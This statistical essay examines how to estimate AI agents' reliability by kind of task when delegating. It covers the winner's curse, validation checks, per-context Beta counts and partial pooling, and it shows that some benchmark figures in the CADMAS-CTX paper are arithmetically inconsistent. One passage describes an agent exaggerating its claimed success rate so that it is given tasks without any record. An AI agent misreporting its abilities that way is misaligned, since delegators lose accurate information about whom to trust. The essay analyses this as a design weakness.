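With 24 trials per cell, the measured success rate of an agent whose true rate is 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 24), or about 0.10, almost twice the reported gain. Suppose 14 agents each succeed at exactly half of all tasks, whatever the app, with independent results. The agent with the highest measured rate on each app would exceed its true rate by about 0.17 on average, and the agent with the highest measured rate overall would exceed its true rate by about 0.07. The test would then show a skill gap of about 0.11, although the true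 gap is zero.

Although the real agents are not equally good and weak ones rarely win by luck, three evenly matched contenders would be enough to produce a gap of about 0.054 from independent noise alone. Agents also tend to pass and fail the same tasks, which makes comparisons between them less noisy and would shrink that gap somewhat. *HyperAgent* (2026) describes AppWorld's 168 tasks as 56 scenarios in three variants each. If an agent usually passes or fails all three variants together, 24 trials may give only as much information as eight independent ones, and the standard error is closer to 0.18, which would widen the gap.

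Xia and Wang use the same tasks to choose the winners and to score them, and they report no held-out data, confidence interval or significance test for the gain. They argue that the gain is not an artefact because it appears in both the graded score and the success rate. But both measures come from the same runs, so the same chance variation affects both. The pattern across difficulty levels is also ambiguous. The gap was smallest where cells had the most trials and larger where they had only 9 to 12, as would be expected from noise. Noise in the cells also lowers the measured correlation between skills.

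The oracle gap is an even weaker guide, because the oracle gets credit for a task if any of the 14 agents passed it, even by luck. If every agent had an independent 50% chance of passing each task, the oracle would complete nearly all the tasks and the gap would exceed 0.4, even though no agent would be better than another at any task.

Statisticians call this kind of error the *winner's curse*, because the top scorer in a noisy comparison has probably been lucky as well as good. It affects even the choice of a single best agent. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, ranked models on a random half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and scored them on the other half, across 200 splits. The top model's score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average. The skill router picks seven winners, each from about a seventh of the records, so luck can affect its choices more than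 it would a single pick from the whole log.

### Two ways to check the gain

A *split-half check* removes the bias by choosing agents on one set of records and scoring them on another. For the AppWorld log it would go like this:

1. Keep the three variants of each scenario together, and put a random half of each app's scenarios into a selection set.
2. Choose the best overall agent and the best agent for each app from the selection set alone.
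3. Score both choices on the remaining scenarios and record the difference.
4. Swap the halves, then repeat with many random splits and average the differences.

The result is informative because it can be negative. It tends to understate what we could achieve with the full log, because each choice uses only half the evidence. Averaging over 200 splits reduces the effect of chance in any one split, but the splits aren't 200 independent tests, since they all reuse the same results.

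A *permutation check* measures how large a skill gap luck alone tends to produce. The analyst shuffles the app labels among the scenarios and leaves each task's 14 results unchanged. Every agent keeps its overall success rate and hard tasks stay hard for everyone, but the labels are no longer related to which agents succeed. The analyst repeats this a few thousand times, computes the skill gap each time, and compares the observed gap with the resulting range. If a third of the shuffled logs produced a gap of at least 0.054, luck could easily explain an observed gap of that size.

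The two checks can show that most of the apparent gain from choosing the best agent for each task is due to chance. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained the same vision-language model five times, changing only the random seed, and collected 16 answers from each version to each of 240 geometry problems. They counted a problem as covered if a version answered it correctly at least 10% of the time. Choosing the best version for each problem appeared to raise coverage by 0.113 over the best single version. When they redistributed the answers to each problem at random among the five versions, the average gap was still 0.096. When they instead used eight of each version's answers to a problem to choose the best version and the other eight to score it, the gap was 0.020.

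Their redistribution treats the five versions as equally good on each problem, so a difference in overall quality could look like specialisation. They therefore ran a second redistribution that also preserves each version's total number of correct answers. This matters for agents, which usually differ in overall quality. Shuffling the app labels has the same advantage.

A check that finds no gap doesn't prove that one score is enough. In simulations with a real gap of about 0.05, Cakiroglu and colleagues detected it half the time with 16 answers per problem and 90% of the time with 64. A delegator with a short log may therefore be unable to tell whether one score is enough.

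*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) offers an alternative that needs no splitting. It derives confidence intervals for the best performance any router could achieve using a known label, such as the task type, and these intervals remain valid even after someone has picked the best agent for each label. With 14 agents, seven apps and 168 tasks, however, the method needs an interval for each of the 98 agent-app pairs, and their combined uncertainty would be too large to detect a gain of 0.054.

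### How much of the gain is real elsewhere

Other collections of models show similar gains from choosing a model by kind of task. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, or for LLMRouterBench the average score, when the same results are used to choose the models and to score them. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) covers 33 models on 21 datasets, and its figures are as quoted by Shihab and colleagues. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 294 questions of seven types to 14 models that were current in August 2026.

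| | Best single | Best per kind of task | Best per task | Share of the full gap from kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld agents | 48.8 | 54.2 | 79.8 | 17% |
| LLMRouterBench | 68.0 | 73.1 | 91.6 | 22% |
| Lee's models | 83.3 | 90.5 | 93.2 | 72% |

Lee's task types include mathematics, coding, general knowledge and knowing when not to use a tool. These differ from each other far more than consumer apps do, which may be why they account for so much of the gap. Lee also ran everything twice with identical settings and counted an answer only if it was correct both times. Even so, 5.4% of the individual results changed between runs, and five models ranked first across ten reasonable scoring methods. When the leading models are that close, small chance differences decide which one scores highest on each type of task.

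Choosing a model for each kind of task can be worthwhile even when the gain in accuracy is doubtful, because a cheap model may match an expensive one on some kinds of work. Lee finally assigned models by both kind of task and language, and together they answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33. The best single model answered 245 correctly for $7.69.

The gain from choosing the best option for each prompt is smaller when measured on fresh data, but it doesn't always vanish. *VidRouteBench* (2026) compares ways of generating videos, including cheap and expensive settings. When the best option for each prompt was chosen using one random seed and scored on another, 47% of the apparent gain remained. The same procedure showed almost no predictable specialisation among twelve proprietary language models.

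Shihab and colleagues tested routers on eight small models and four sets of questions. An oracle that picked the best model for each question beat the best single model by 10 to 31 percentage points, but the best router that saw only the question recovered at most 14% of that gain. Among eleven policies chosen in advance, the confidence intervals for the best one's gain included zero. An overly complex router can even do worse than the best single model. On LLMRouterBench, one published method averaged 61.3, almost seven points below using the best model for everything.

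### When a single score is the better choice

The correlation of 0.79 in the AppWorld log means that agents good at one app were generally good at the others. Noise in the cells tends to lower the measured correlation, so the true correlation may well be higher. When agents rank nearly the same on every app, a single score loses little information by ignoring the app, and it is much more precise because it uses seven times as many trials. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 0.04 with 168 trials, compared with 0.10 with 24.

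In a simple example of the trade-off, two agents each succeed at about half their tasks and have 24 independent trials in each of seven apps. In each app, one agent's true success rate is 10 percentage points higher than the other's. The table shows how many points a delegator loses on average, compared with always choosing the better agent, by picking one agent for all apps or by picking separately for each app.

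| Apps on which the second agent is better | Loss from a single pick | Loss from separate picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 of 7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 of 7 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 of 7 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

Picking an agent separately for each app loses the same amount in every row because 24 trials identify the better agent only about three times in four. Picking one agent for all apps does better when the order never changes, and slightly better when it changes on just one app. When the order is reversed on two apps, ignoring the app loses more than the extra noise in separate picks does. Longer records favour separate picks because their loss shrinks towards zero, while a single pick remains wrong for some apps if the order differs between them.

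A high correlation across the whole pool is therefore only a rough guide. The AppWorld pool includes agents built on much weaker models, which do badly at everything and push the correlation up. A delegator would do better to drop the agents they would never use and test the rest on held-out tasks. Newer results would also help, and *Not All Skills Help* (2026) reports AppWorld runs with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the 2024 agents, the log is not firm evidence for preferring seven winners to one, nor is it a reason to trust the overall winner equally with every app.

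## Keeping separate counts for each kind of task

The simplest way to make an agent's score depend on the kind of task is to keep a separate Beta count for each kind. The coding agent's 81 successes and 9 failures on short edits give Beta(82, 10), with a mean of 0.891 and a standard deviation of 0.032. Its 3 successes and 7 failures on long debugging jobs give Beta(4, 8), with a mean of 0.333 and a standard deviation of 0.131.

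The debugging estimate is rough. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.61, so the agent might fail at nine debugging jobs in ten or succeed at more than half. The estimate is still precise enough for some decisions. If delegating is worthwhile only above an 80% chance of success, as in the earlier example, the delegator should keep the debugging jobs, because under Beta(4, 8) the probability that the agent's success rate exceeds 0.8 is only about 1 in 4,000.

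### Which contexts to separate

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a marketplace in which each agent has a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate. Another has done only 50 debugging tasks, but also 30 security audits with an 85% success rate. When a client needs an audit of a financial contract that handles $10 million, the marketplace ignores the debugging cards and ranks the second agent higher.

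Another, less obvious context in the example is how the work was checked. The first agent's card lists ten security tasks, but only automated scanners verified them, while experts reviewed the other agent's audits. Passing a scan and passing an expert review are different outcomes, and a rate that combined them would describe neither. Chishti and colleagues report no experiment and leave open how to treat agents with no record.

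*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its reputation module as context-aware, but the module combines completion rate, timeliness and other measures into one weighted score instead of keeping a separate score for each context. The paper's experiments measure attack detection and speed, not whether the score predicts success.

The list of task types should come from the delegator's own work, because public benchmarks can have a very different mix. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, but well under half of the messages in sessions with at least three user messages. The other messages included questions, planning,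 code review and running commands. Three public collections of coding sessions also had visibly different mixes.

A delegator can also use software to sort tasks into types. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) grouped prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, by similarity of meaning and computed each model's win rate in each group. This avoids defining categories by hand, but prompts with similar meanings can differ in difficulty. For example, a one-line fix and a week-long investigation in the same codebase could easily end up in the same group.

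How finely to cut depends on how many trials there are. Suppose a cell holds n trials, half from each of two kinds of task whose true success rates differ by d. A pooled estimate is off by d/2 for each kind on average, and its variance is about p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average rate. Splitting the cell removes the bias but doubles the variance, so it reduces the expected squared error only if

d²/4 > p(1 − p)/n

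When p is near 0.5, this means d must exceed 1/√n. To justify the split, the difference must exceed 10 percentage points with 100 trials, 20 points with 25 trials, and about 38 points with seven.

### How quickly the evidence runs out

Cells multiply fast. Six task types, four sets of tools, three prompt styles and two software versions make 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 144 cells per agent. With 20 agents there are 2,880 cells, and 10,000 trials spread evenly over them would leave about 3.5 in each. The number needed depends on the question:

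| What the delegator wants from one cell | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% interval of ±0.1, for a rate near 0.5 | 96 |
| A 95% interval of ±0.1, for a rate near 0.9 | 35 |
| 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, with no failures | 299 |
| The same, with one failure | 473 |

The first two rows come from the usual sample-size formula, 1.96² × p(1 − p)/0.1². The third holds because an agent that fails 1% of the time would complete 299 tasks in a row with probability 0.99^299, just under 5%. Even an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 tasks without a failure.

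Reaching 96 trials in every cell would take about 276,000 trials. With three or four trials per cell, the winner's curse is severe. If 20 agents each succeed at half the tasks of one kind and each has three trials, there is a 93% chance that at least one has a perfect record. The posterior mean for that agent's success rate would be 0.8, although its true rate is 0.5.

Real records are also uneven across kinds of task. In the long sessions that Slinko and colleagues studied, requests to explain how the project's code works made up 6.1% of messages. At that rate, an agent would have to handle nearly 1,600 messages to accumulate 96 such requests. Public test results are too sparse to make up for this. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, assembled results for 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, with an average of only 1.2 trials per pair of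 agent and task.

A delegator with too few trials for some kinds of task can merge their counts, use evidence from one kind to help estimate reliability on another, or collect more trials where the results could affect the choice of agent. Merging is the crudest option, but it requires no further assumptions about how the kinds of task are related.

### Labelling a task before anyone runs it

Separate counts are useful only if someone can tell which category a task belongs to before it starts. Some categories are easy to identify. In *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026), language models given no examples identified the programming language of a request with 88% to 99.9% accuracy, depending on the language.

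The purpose of a request is harder to label. Slinko and colleagues had three language models sort the messages from 100 sessions into 16 types, and on average two models gave the same label 76.1% of the time. If each message has one correct label, at least one model is wrong whenever two disagree, so the models' average accuracy is at most about 88%. It may be lower, because models can agree on a wrong label, and the study had no human labels to check against.

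Task difficulty is even harder to predict. Krsteski and Meyer tried to predict it from task descriptions and other information available before a run. The rank correlation between predicted and measured difficulty was 0.399 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 on a benchmark that was new to the predictor. Asking the agent is also unreliable. Garikaparthi (2026) found in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that models overestimated the duration of their own tasks by a factor of four to seven. Scaling their estimates down would not be enough, because the models also did no better than chance at ordering pairs of tasks chosen so that the one that sounded more complicated was not the slower one.

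Even a small rate of labelling errors can ruin the estimate for a rare kind of task. Suppose a labeller is right 90% of the time on both edits and debugging jobs. Given 90 edits and 10 debugging jobs, it will label about nine of each as debugging. If the agent's true success rate is 90% on edits and 30% on debugging, those 18 trials will include about 11 successes, giving Beta(12, 8) with a mean of 0.60. This estimate is twice the true rate for debugging, and more trials won't correct it if the labeller's error rate stays the same.

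The 0.60 figure is the success rate for tasks labelled as debugging, half of which are really edits, and it will predict the outcome of the next one well if nothing else changes. But if the work shifts to equal numbers of edits and debugging jobs, 90% of the tasks with that label will be real debugging jobs, and the agent will complete only 36% of the tasks with that label. Labelling errors therefore bring back a milder form of the original problem, in which a change in the mix of tasks makes an estimate wrong.

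### CADMAS-CTX

*CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) builds a complete delegation system around separate counts. Its motivating case is a coding agent like the one in the running example. The system works as follows:

1. Each agent lists the skills it offers. Within each skill, a labeller sorts tasks by difficulty (easy, medium or hard), by whether the task is isolated or part of a chain of dependent steps, and by whether it needs tools. This makes 12 contexts per skill.
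2. Each agent keeps its own Beta count for every other agent in every context. The count starts at Beta(κc, κ(1 − c)), where c is the success rate that the other agent claims for itself and κ is the number of imaginary trials that the claim is worth.
3. An agent's score is its posterior mean minus half its posterior standard deviation. The agent with the highest score receives the task and divides it into subtasks.
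4. For each subtask, that agent compares its own score with those of the others. It delegates only if the best of them scores more than 0.05 higher.
5. A judge marks the result as a success or failure, and the agent in charge adds it to the count for that context alone.

With flat starting points, the coding agent scores 0.333 − 0.065 = 0.268 on debugging. Rival C, with seven successes in ten debugging jobs, scores 0.667 − 0.065 = 0.601. The difference is far above the margin, so the coding agent would hand the job to Rival C. It would keep the short edits, on which it scores 0.875, unless another agent scored above 0.925.

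The penalty is meant to stop agents with few trials from winning, but the starting point in step 2 can let them win by claiming a high success rate. An agent that claims a 90% success rate starts with a standard deviation below 0.3 whatever the value of κ, so its score is above 0.75. It would get the debugging job ahead of rival C without a single trial. Qiao argues that real results soon override an inflated claim, which is true if κ is small. With κ = 2, one failure lowers the newcomer's score to 0.48. With κ = 10, the score would fall below rival C's only after four failures in a row. Qiao gives no value for κ, and because the agents don't share their counts, each would have to discover the exaggeration for itself.

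### What separation achieves in simulation

Qiao first tested the system on simulated agents, with 200 tasks and 30 repetitions. In the "context flip", agent A succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones, while agent B's rates are the reverse. In the "sparse bucket", a new context arrives in which the specialists have no record. Their true success rate there is 35%, compared with 40% for a generalist. The table shows how often each rule chose the wrong agent. Thompson sampling draws one random value from each agent's posterior and picks the agent with the highest draw.

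| Rule | Hard tasks after the flip | New context |
|---|---|---|
| One count per skill | 100% | 100% |
| Separate counts, highest mean | 1.1% | 13.6% |
| Separate counts, Thompson sampling | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Separate counts, mean minus half a standard deviation | 0.7% | 0% |

After the flip, almost all of the improvement comes from keeping separate counts. The penalty accounts for only 0.4 of the 99.3 points, which is less than the variation between repetitions. Another run of the same condition gave 2.1% for the highest mean, so even the 0.4-point difference is uncertain.

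The penalty matters in the new context, but the simulation was set up in its favour there. The untried specialists had a true rate of 35%, which was worse than the generalist's, so never trying them was always the correct choice. It would have been the wrong choice every time if their true rate had been 45%.

Qiao also added random noise to each task's chance of success and concluded that the penalty absorbs this noise. The test could hardly have shown otherwise, because each trial still ends in a pass or a fail, and noise that averages to zero leaves the overall chance of a pass almost unchanged. The claim that mislabelled tasks widen the posterior, and so make the system more cautious, reflects the same misunderstanding. The variance of a Beta posterior depends only on its mean and the number of trials. In the labelling example above, the errors reduced the standard deviation from 0.131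 to 0.107 because they put more trials in the debugging cell.

### The benchmark results

Tests on real models support separate counts less strongly than the simulations do. Qiao compared two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 200 programming problems. GPT-4o solved 91.2% of the 112 easy problems and 38.0% of the 88 hard ones, while Claude solved 89.5% and 56.5%. These figures imply overall rates of 67.8% for GPT-4o and 75.0% for Claude, a wider gap than Qiao suggests in describing the two as roughly equal on a single score. Someone choosing by overall score would therefore use Claude for every problem, and choosing separately for easy and hard problems would raise the overall rate only to 75.9%.

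The main result is on GAIA, the benchmark of general assistance tasks, where three GPT-4o agents shared the work. Qiao reports an overall accuracy of 0.442 for CADMAS-CTX, against 0.381 with one count per skill. These figures are impossible given the others in the paper. Qiao states that the benchmark has 54 tasks at Level 1, 25 at Level 2 and 86 at Level 3, and reports accuracies of 0.485 at Level 1 and 0.180 at Level 3. Even if the system had solved every Level 2 task, its overall accuracy would have been

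(54 × 0.485 + 25 × 1 + 86 × 0.180) / 165 = 0.404

The other three systems have the same problem. They are AutoGen (a framework in which agents coordinate by conversation), a router trained on task features, and the single count per skill.

| System | Reported overall accuracy | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 0.354 | 0.336 |
| Trained router | 0.362 | 0.343 |
| One count per skill | 0.381 | 0.336 |
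| CADMAS-CTX | 0.442 | 0.404 |

The stated numbers of tasks are wrong. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) and *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) both give 53 tasks at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3. The overall accuracies are possible with those numbers, but Qiao's explanation, which credits caution on Level 3 for CADMAS-CTX's advantage over the single count, no longer holds. CADMAS-CTX would need an accuracy of about 0.495 at Level 2, slightly higher than on the easier Level 1 tasks. About two-thirds of its advantage would come from Level 2, for which Qiao reports no figures. The Level 3 advantage would shrink to about three tasks out of 26, and Qiao assumes 86 Level 3 tasks when arguing that it is statistically significant.

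The results on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, are also inconsistent. Qiao reports success rates for isolated issues, chained issues and both combined, and these three rates imply what share of the issues was isolated. That share should be the same for every system, but it is 57% to 59% for the three comparison systems and 76% for CADMAS-CTX, a difference far too large to come from rounding. With the stated split of about 185 isolated and 115 chained issues, the combined rate for CADMAS-CTX would be 30.2% instead of 31.4%, and its lead over the single count would fall from 9.1 points to 7.1.

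Two other findings are at least consistent with the arithmetic. On GAIA, going from three contexts to 12 lowered the reported accuracy from 0.442 to 0.395, as expected when each cell has fewer observations. On SWE-bench Lite, the success rate fell from 32.8% with perfect labels to 29.5% with labels that were 70% accurate and 21.8% with labels that were 50% accurate. With two contexts, labels that are 50% accurate are random, so both cells contain the same mix of issues and the system should do about as well as a single count, which scored 22.3%. Given the errors elsewhere, though, none of the benchmark figures is a sound estimate of how much a delegator would gain from separate counts.

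### Pessimistic and optimistic scores

Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation makes a score *pessimistic*, and adding one makes it *optimistic*. The difference matters because delegators usually learn about an agent only by giving it work.

Suppose agent P would succeed at 70% of debugging jobs and agent Q at 50%. P fails its first two jobs, which happens 9% of the time, and Q completes one of two. Starting from flat priors, P has the posterior Beta(1, 3) and a CADMAS-CTX score of 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, while Q has Beta(2, 2) and a score of 0.50 − 0.11 = 0.39. Q therefore gets the next job. As Q's record grows, the penalty subtracted from its score shrinks and the score tends towards 0.5. P's score stays at 0.15 because P gets no work. P would get another chance only if Q did very badly, for example by failing its next six jobs.

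A fixed optimistic bonus of half a standard deviation would raise P's score only to 0.35, which is still below Q's long-run rate. UCB1, the standard optimistic rule, adds a bonus that grows slowly with the total number of trials and shrinks as the agent's own trials increase. While an agent goes unused, its score therefore rises until someone tries it again. Thompson sampling also gives P more work. Even when Q's rate is firmly established at 0.5, a random draw from P's distribution, Beta(1, 3), exceeds it one time in eight.

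Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bandit Social Learning* that this failure is general. They consider two options with fixed success rates and a series of choosers who all see the full record. If the choosers are pessimistic, the probability that none of them ever picks the better option is above zero and does not shrink with time. The result needs only mild conditions, such as a few initial trials of each option and success rates that are not too close to 0 or 1. Similar failures occur when choosers use the plain average, a fixed bonus or Beta posteriors.

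This undermines the guarantee that Qiao gives for CADMAS-CTX. *Regret* is the expected number of successes lost by not always choosing the best agent for each context. Qiao states that the system's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so the average loss per task would approach zero. That bound holds for rules such as UCB1. Qiao's proof requires the weight on the standard deviation to grow over time, but the system fixes it at 0.5. The proof also treats subtracting the standard deviation as equivalent to adding it. A pessimistic rule's regret can grow in proportion to the number of tasks, as it does for a single score that ignores context.

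The context flip didn't expose this weakness because the agents' success rates differed by 65 points. Almost any rule can detect a gap that large, but smaller gaps are harder to detect. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models delegate arithmetic questions to one of two agents with success rates of 60% and 50%. In 30 runs of 50 questions each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually settled on one agent within the first few questions and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. An optimistic rule usually found the better agent.

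Getting stuck on a favourite does less harm when many candidates are good, since the favourite is likely to be one of them. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that always choosing the option with the highest average reward from a random subset is close to optimal in some settings with very many options.

A pessimistic score is safer for a job that nobody can undo. Starting from flat priors, an agent with three successes in three trials has a posterior mean of 0.80, slightly above the 0.79 of an agent with 80 successes in 100. The CADMAS-CTX penalty lowers these scores to 0.72 and 0.77, so the agent with the longer record ranks higher. For routine jobs whose mistakes are easy to fix, an optimistic score is better because it gives the agent with three trials a chance to build a longer record.

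## Borrowing evidence between kinds of task

When each cell is counted separately, the coding agent has ten trials of long debugging and none of database migration, and its 90 short edits contribute nothing to either estimate. *Borrowing*, also called partial pooling, lets results from one cell inform the estimate for another. The simplest way is to count each trial from the other cell as a fraction of a direct trial. At a weight of 0.1, the 90 edits count as nine extra debugging trials, with 8.1 successes.

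The extra trials reduce the estimate's variance, but they also bias it towards the success rate on the other kind of task. Suppose the agent's true success rate on debugging is 0.3, and a delegator adds 90 trials of another kind, weighted at 0.1, to the results of ten debugging jobs. The error of the combined estimate depends on the agent's true success rate on the other kind of task. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the sum of the variance and the squared bias.

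| True rate on the other kind of task | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 0 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| 0.7 | 0.189 | 0.080 | 0.206 |
| 0.9 | 0.284 | 0.078 | 0.295 |

Borrowing cuts the error by almost half when the two rates are equal, and doubles it when the other rate is 0.9. At this weight, borrowing helps only if the rates differ by less than about 25 percentage points. Ten debugging jobs are too few to measure that gap well, so the delegator needs some other reason to think that results on one kind of task help predict results on the other.

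### Similarity between contexts

Early researchers on trust used descriptions of the tasks to justify applying evidence from one task to another. Cerutti and his co-authors assumed that a measure of similarity was available and used it to discount an old rating. They worked in *subjective logic*, where an opinion about an agent divides one unit between belief that it will succeed, disbelief, and uncertainty. In the usual conversion from counts, 81 successes and 9 failures give a belief of 81/92 (about 0.88), a disbelief of 9/92 (about 0.10) and an uncertainty of 2/92 (about 0.02). Another opinion expresses confidence that the old rating applies in the new context.

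Cerutti and colleagues set four requirements for combining the two opinions. Full confidence in the rating should leave it unchanged, complete disbelief in the rating should become complete disbelief in the agent, complete uncertainty about the rating should become complete uncertainty about the agent, and belief should never rise. None of eleven existing operators met all four, so the team built a new one from the geometry of the triangle that contains all possible opinions. The new operator multiplies the two belief values. If the delegator's confidence has a belief of 0.5, the agent's 0.88 falls to 0.44. The remainder goes to disbelief or uncertainty, depending on whether the delegator disbelieves the rating or is uncertain about it.

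That last distinction is useful because a sandstorm that usually breaks a sensor is a reason to expect failure, while an unfamiliar task is only a reason to be unsure. The ban on raising belief is harder to defend. An agent that completes 30% of long debugging jobs probably does better on one-line fixes, but a rule that can only discount can't represent this.

Other researchers computed the similarity itself. *Trust Evaluation Using an Improved Context Similarity Measurement* (Raeesi, Morid and Shajari, 2014) describes a popular method that arranges contexts in an *ontology tree*, a hierarchy of categories, and calculates the similarity of two contexts as one divided by the number of steps between them. Another method compares keywords. In an example the paper cites, a file server has one service that accepts PDF files, with the keywords "write", "pdf" and "file", and another that accepts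 DOC files, with "write", "doc" and "file". The services share two of four distinct keywords, so their similarity is 0.5.

One way to use the similarity is to multiply the known trust value by it. A server that handles 90% of PDF uploads correctly would then get a score of 45% for DOC files, which is hard to believe when the two jobs differ so little. The score is so low because multiplication counts unfamiliarity with DOC files as evidence of failure.

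Raeesi and his co-authors improved the tree by weighting each link according to how often the two category names appear together on web pages. They tested it on customer reviews of eBay, Amazon, Overstock and Beach Camera, predicting a seller's rating in one product category from its rating in another. Weighting the links reduced prediction error by 8% to 21% compared with counting steps. The error was smallest when the known category was the seller's strong one, such as books for Amazon, which they attribute to the seller's expertise. A simpler explanation may be that the formula lowers the predicted rating for the second category, so it is most accurate when that rating really is lower.

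A weighted average avoids that problem. Bradshaw, Rehák and colleagues simulated an aid agency that hires transporters after a disaster in *Representing Context for Multiagent Trust Modeling*. Each job is a point in a three-dimensional space of cargo type, cargo size and road quality. Evidence from a job at distance d from the new one gets the weight e^(−d), so dissimilar jobs have little influence as long as closer evidence exists. The distances use logarithms because the difference between 20 and 30 tonnes matters more than the difference between 2,000 and 2,010. If the jobs differed only in size and its coefficient were 1, the weights for these two pairs would be 0.67 and 0.995.

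In the simulations, ordinary trust scores did slightly better when the transporters' performance didn't depend on the job, because the scores learned faster. Context-aware scores did much better when performance depended on the cargo. They did worse when all three features mattered but the distance measure gave too much weight to the type of cargo. Little storage was needed, since about 12 typical jobs, found by clustering, worked slightly better than a regular grid of 2,197 points.

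Rehák and Pechoucek (2007), in *Trust Modeling with Context Representation and Generalized Identities*, added the agent's identity to the same space, so that evidence about one agent can inform the estimate for a similar one. Two agents that share a model and a scaffold but differ in one tool would be close together. Someone still has to test whether agents that are close together are similarly reliable, because the leaderboards ranked the same models differently in different scaffolds.

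All these methods depend on someone choosing a good measure of similarity in advance.

### Taking the weights from results

The estimator that Xia and Wang propose can take its weights from the agents' results instead. For agent i and skill k, it is

estimate(i, k) = Σ W(k, j) × n(i, j) × o(i, j) / Σ W(k, j) × n(i, j)

Both sums run over every skill j. The agent has n(i, j) trials on skill j, with an observed success rate of o(i, j). W(k, j) is the weight that evidence from skill j gets in the estimate for skill k, and direct evidence always has a weight of 1. The other weights determine the method:

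- *No borrowing* sets them all to 0, which gives the separate success rates.
- *Full pooling* sets them all to 1, which gives one score per agent.
- *Fixed coupling* uses a constant, β, for skills that the designer has grouped together, and 0 for the rest.
- *Adaptive coupling* uses β times the correlation between the two skills across agents, or 0 if that correlation is negative.

Xia and Wang compared the first three methods on 12 simulated agents and four skills, arranged in two correlated groups, with 500 runs per setting. They measured *routing regret*, the gap between the best agent's true success rate on a skill and the chosen agent's, averaged over the skills. When the agents differed strongly and each cell had one trial, regret was 0.176 without borrowing and 0.107 with fixed coupling, a difference of about seven successes per 100 tasks. The advantage faded as trials accumulated,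 because the direct evidence became good enough to use alone. When the agents were similar, one score per agent was enough.

Almost all the benefit of borrowing appeared by β = 0.1, probably because a small weight is enough to break ties. If each cell holds a single pass or fail, many agents have identical records on a skill. With β = 0.1, an agent that passed on both the target skill and a related one scores 1, an agent that passed only on the target scores 1/1.1 = 0.91, and an agent that passed only on the related skill scores 0.09. The related result separates the first two agents, which would otherwise tie, but both still score far above the third.

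Fixed coupling performed worse by 0.018 when the skills were uncorrelated, because it brought in irrelevant results. Adaptive coupling did no harm at any level of correlation in the simulations, but it is less dependable with very short records. Among 12 agents, two unrelated skills will often show a correlation of about 0.3 by chance, and noise weakens the measured correlation between skills that are related. Adaptive coupling may therefore borrow too little when each cell has only a trial or two, which is when borrowing would help most.

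### Success levels and deviations

Regret depends only on which agent the router chooses, so these simulations don't show whether the estimated success rates are accurate. For the coding agent, they can be badly wrong. The debugging record alone gave a mean of 0.333 and a standard deviation of 0.131. Adding the edits at a weight of 0.1 gives

Beta(1 + 3 + 8.1, 1 + 7 + 0.9) = Beta(12.1, 8.9)

The mean rises to 0.576, further from the true rate of 0.3, while the standard deviation falls to 0.105. The new 95% interval, about 0.37 to 0.77, excludes the true rate.

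Even a weight of 0.1 can have a large effect if it multiplies enough trials. If the agent had completed 810 of 900 edits, the same weight would give Beta(85, 17), with a mean of 0.833. This matches the original posterior, which pooled all 100 trials into one count.

In the simulations, the agents' cells had similar numbers of trials, so borrowing from an easy skill raised every agent's estimate by a similar amount and mostly preserved their ranking. Real records are uneven, so borrowing can change the ranking. Rival C, with seven successes in ten debugging jobs and no edits, has an estimate of 0.667. If the coding agent keeps completing 90% of its edits, its debugging estimate will overtake rival C's after about 170 edits, even if it does no more debugging jobs.

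Estimating the weights from correlations doesn't prevent this. Suppose three agents succeed at 95%, 90% and 85% of edits, and at 35%, 30% and 25% of debugging jobs. The correlation between the two skills is 1, so adaptive coupling borrows at full strength, even though each agent's two rates are 60 points apart. The correlation formula subtracts each skill's average before comparing the skills. A high correlation therefore means that agents better than average at edits also tend to be better than average at debugging, however far apart the two averages are.

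What the delegator should borrow is the agent's *deviation* from the average on each kind of task. Here is one way to do it for the coding agent, with made-up averages for comparable agents of 85% on edits and 25% on debugging:

1. Convert the rates to log-odds, so that adding a deviation can never push a rate above 100%. The coding agent's 90% on edits becomes 2.20 and the average of 85% becomes 1.73, so its deviation is about +0.46.
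2. Decide how much of the deviation carries over to debugging. If half does, the predicted log-odds for debugging are −1.10 + 0.23 = −0.87, which is a success rate of 29.6%.
3. Decide how many trials the prediction is worth. If true debugging rates typically differ from such predictions by 15 percentage points, the formula for the variance of a Beta distribution gives 0.296 × 0.704 / 0.15² − 1, or about eight trials.
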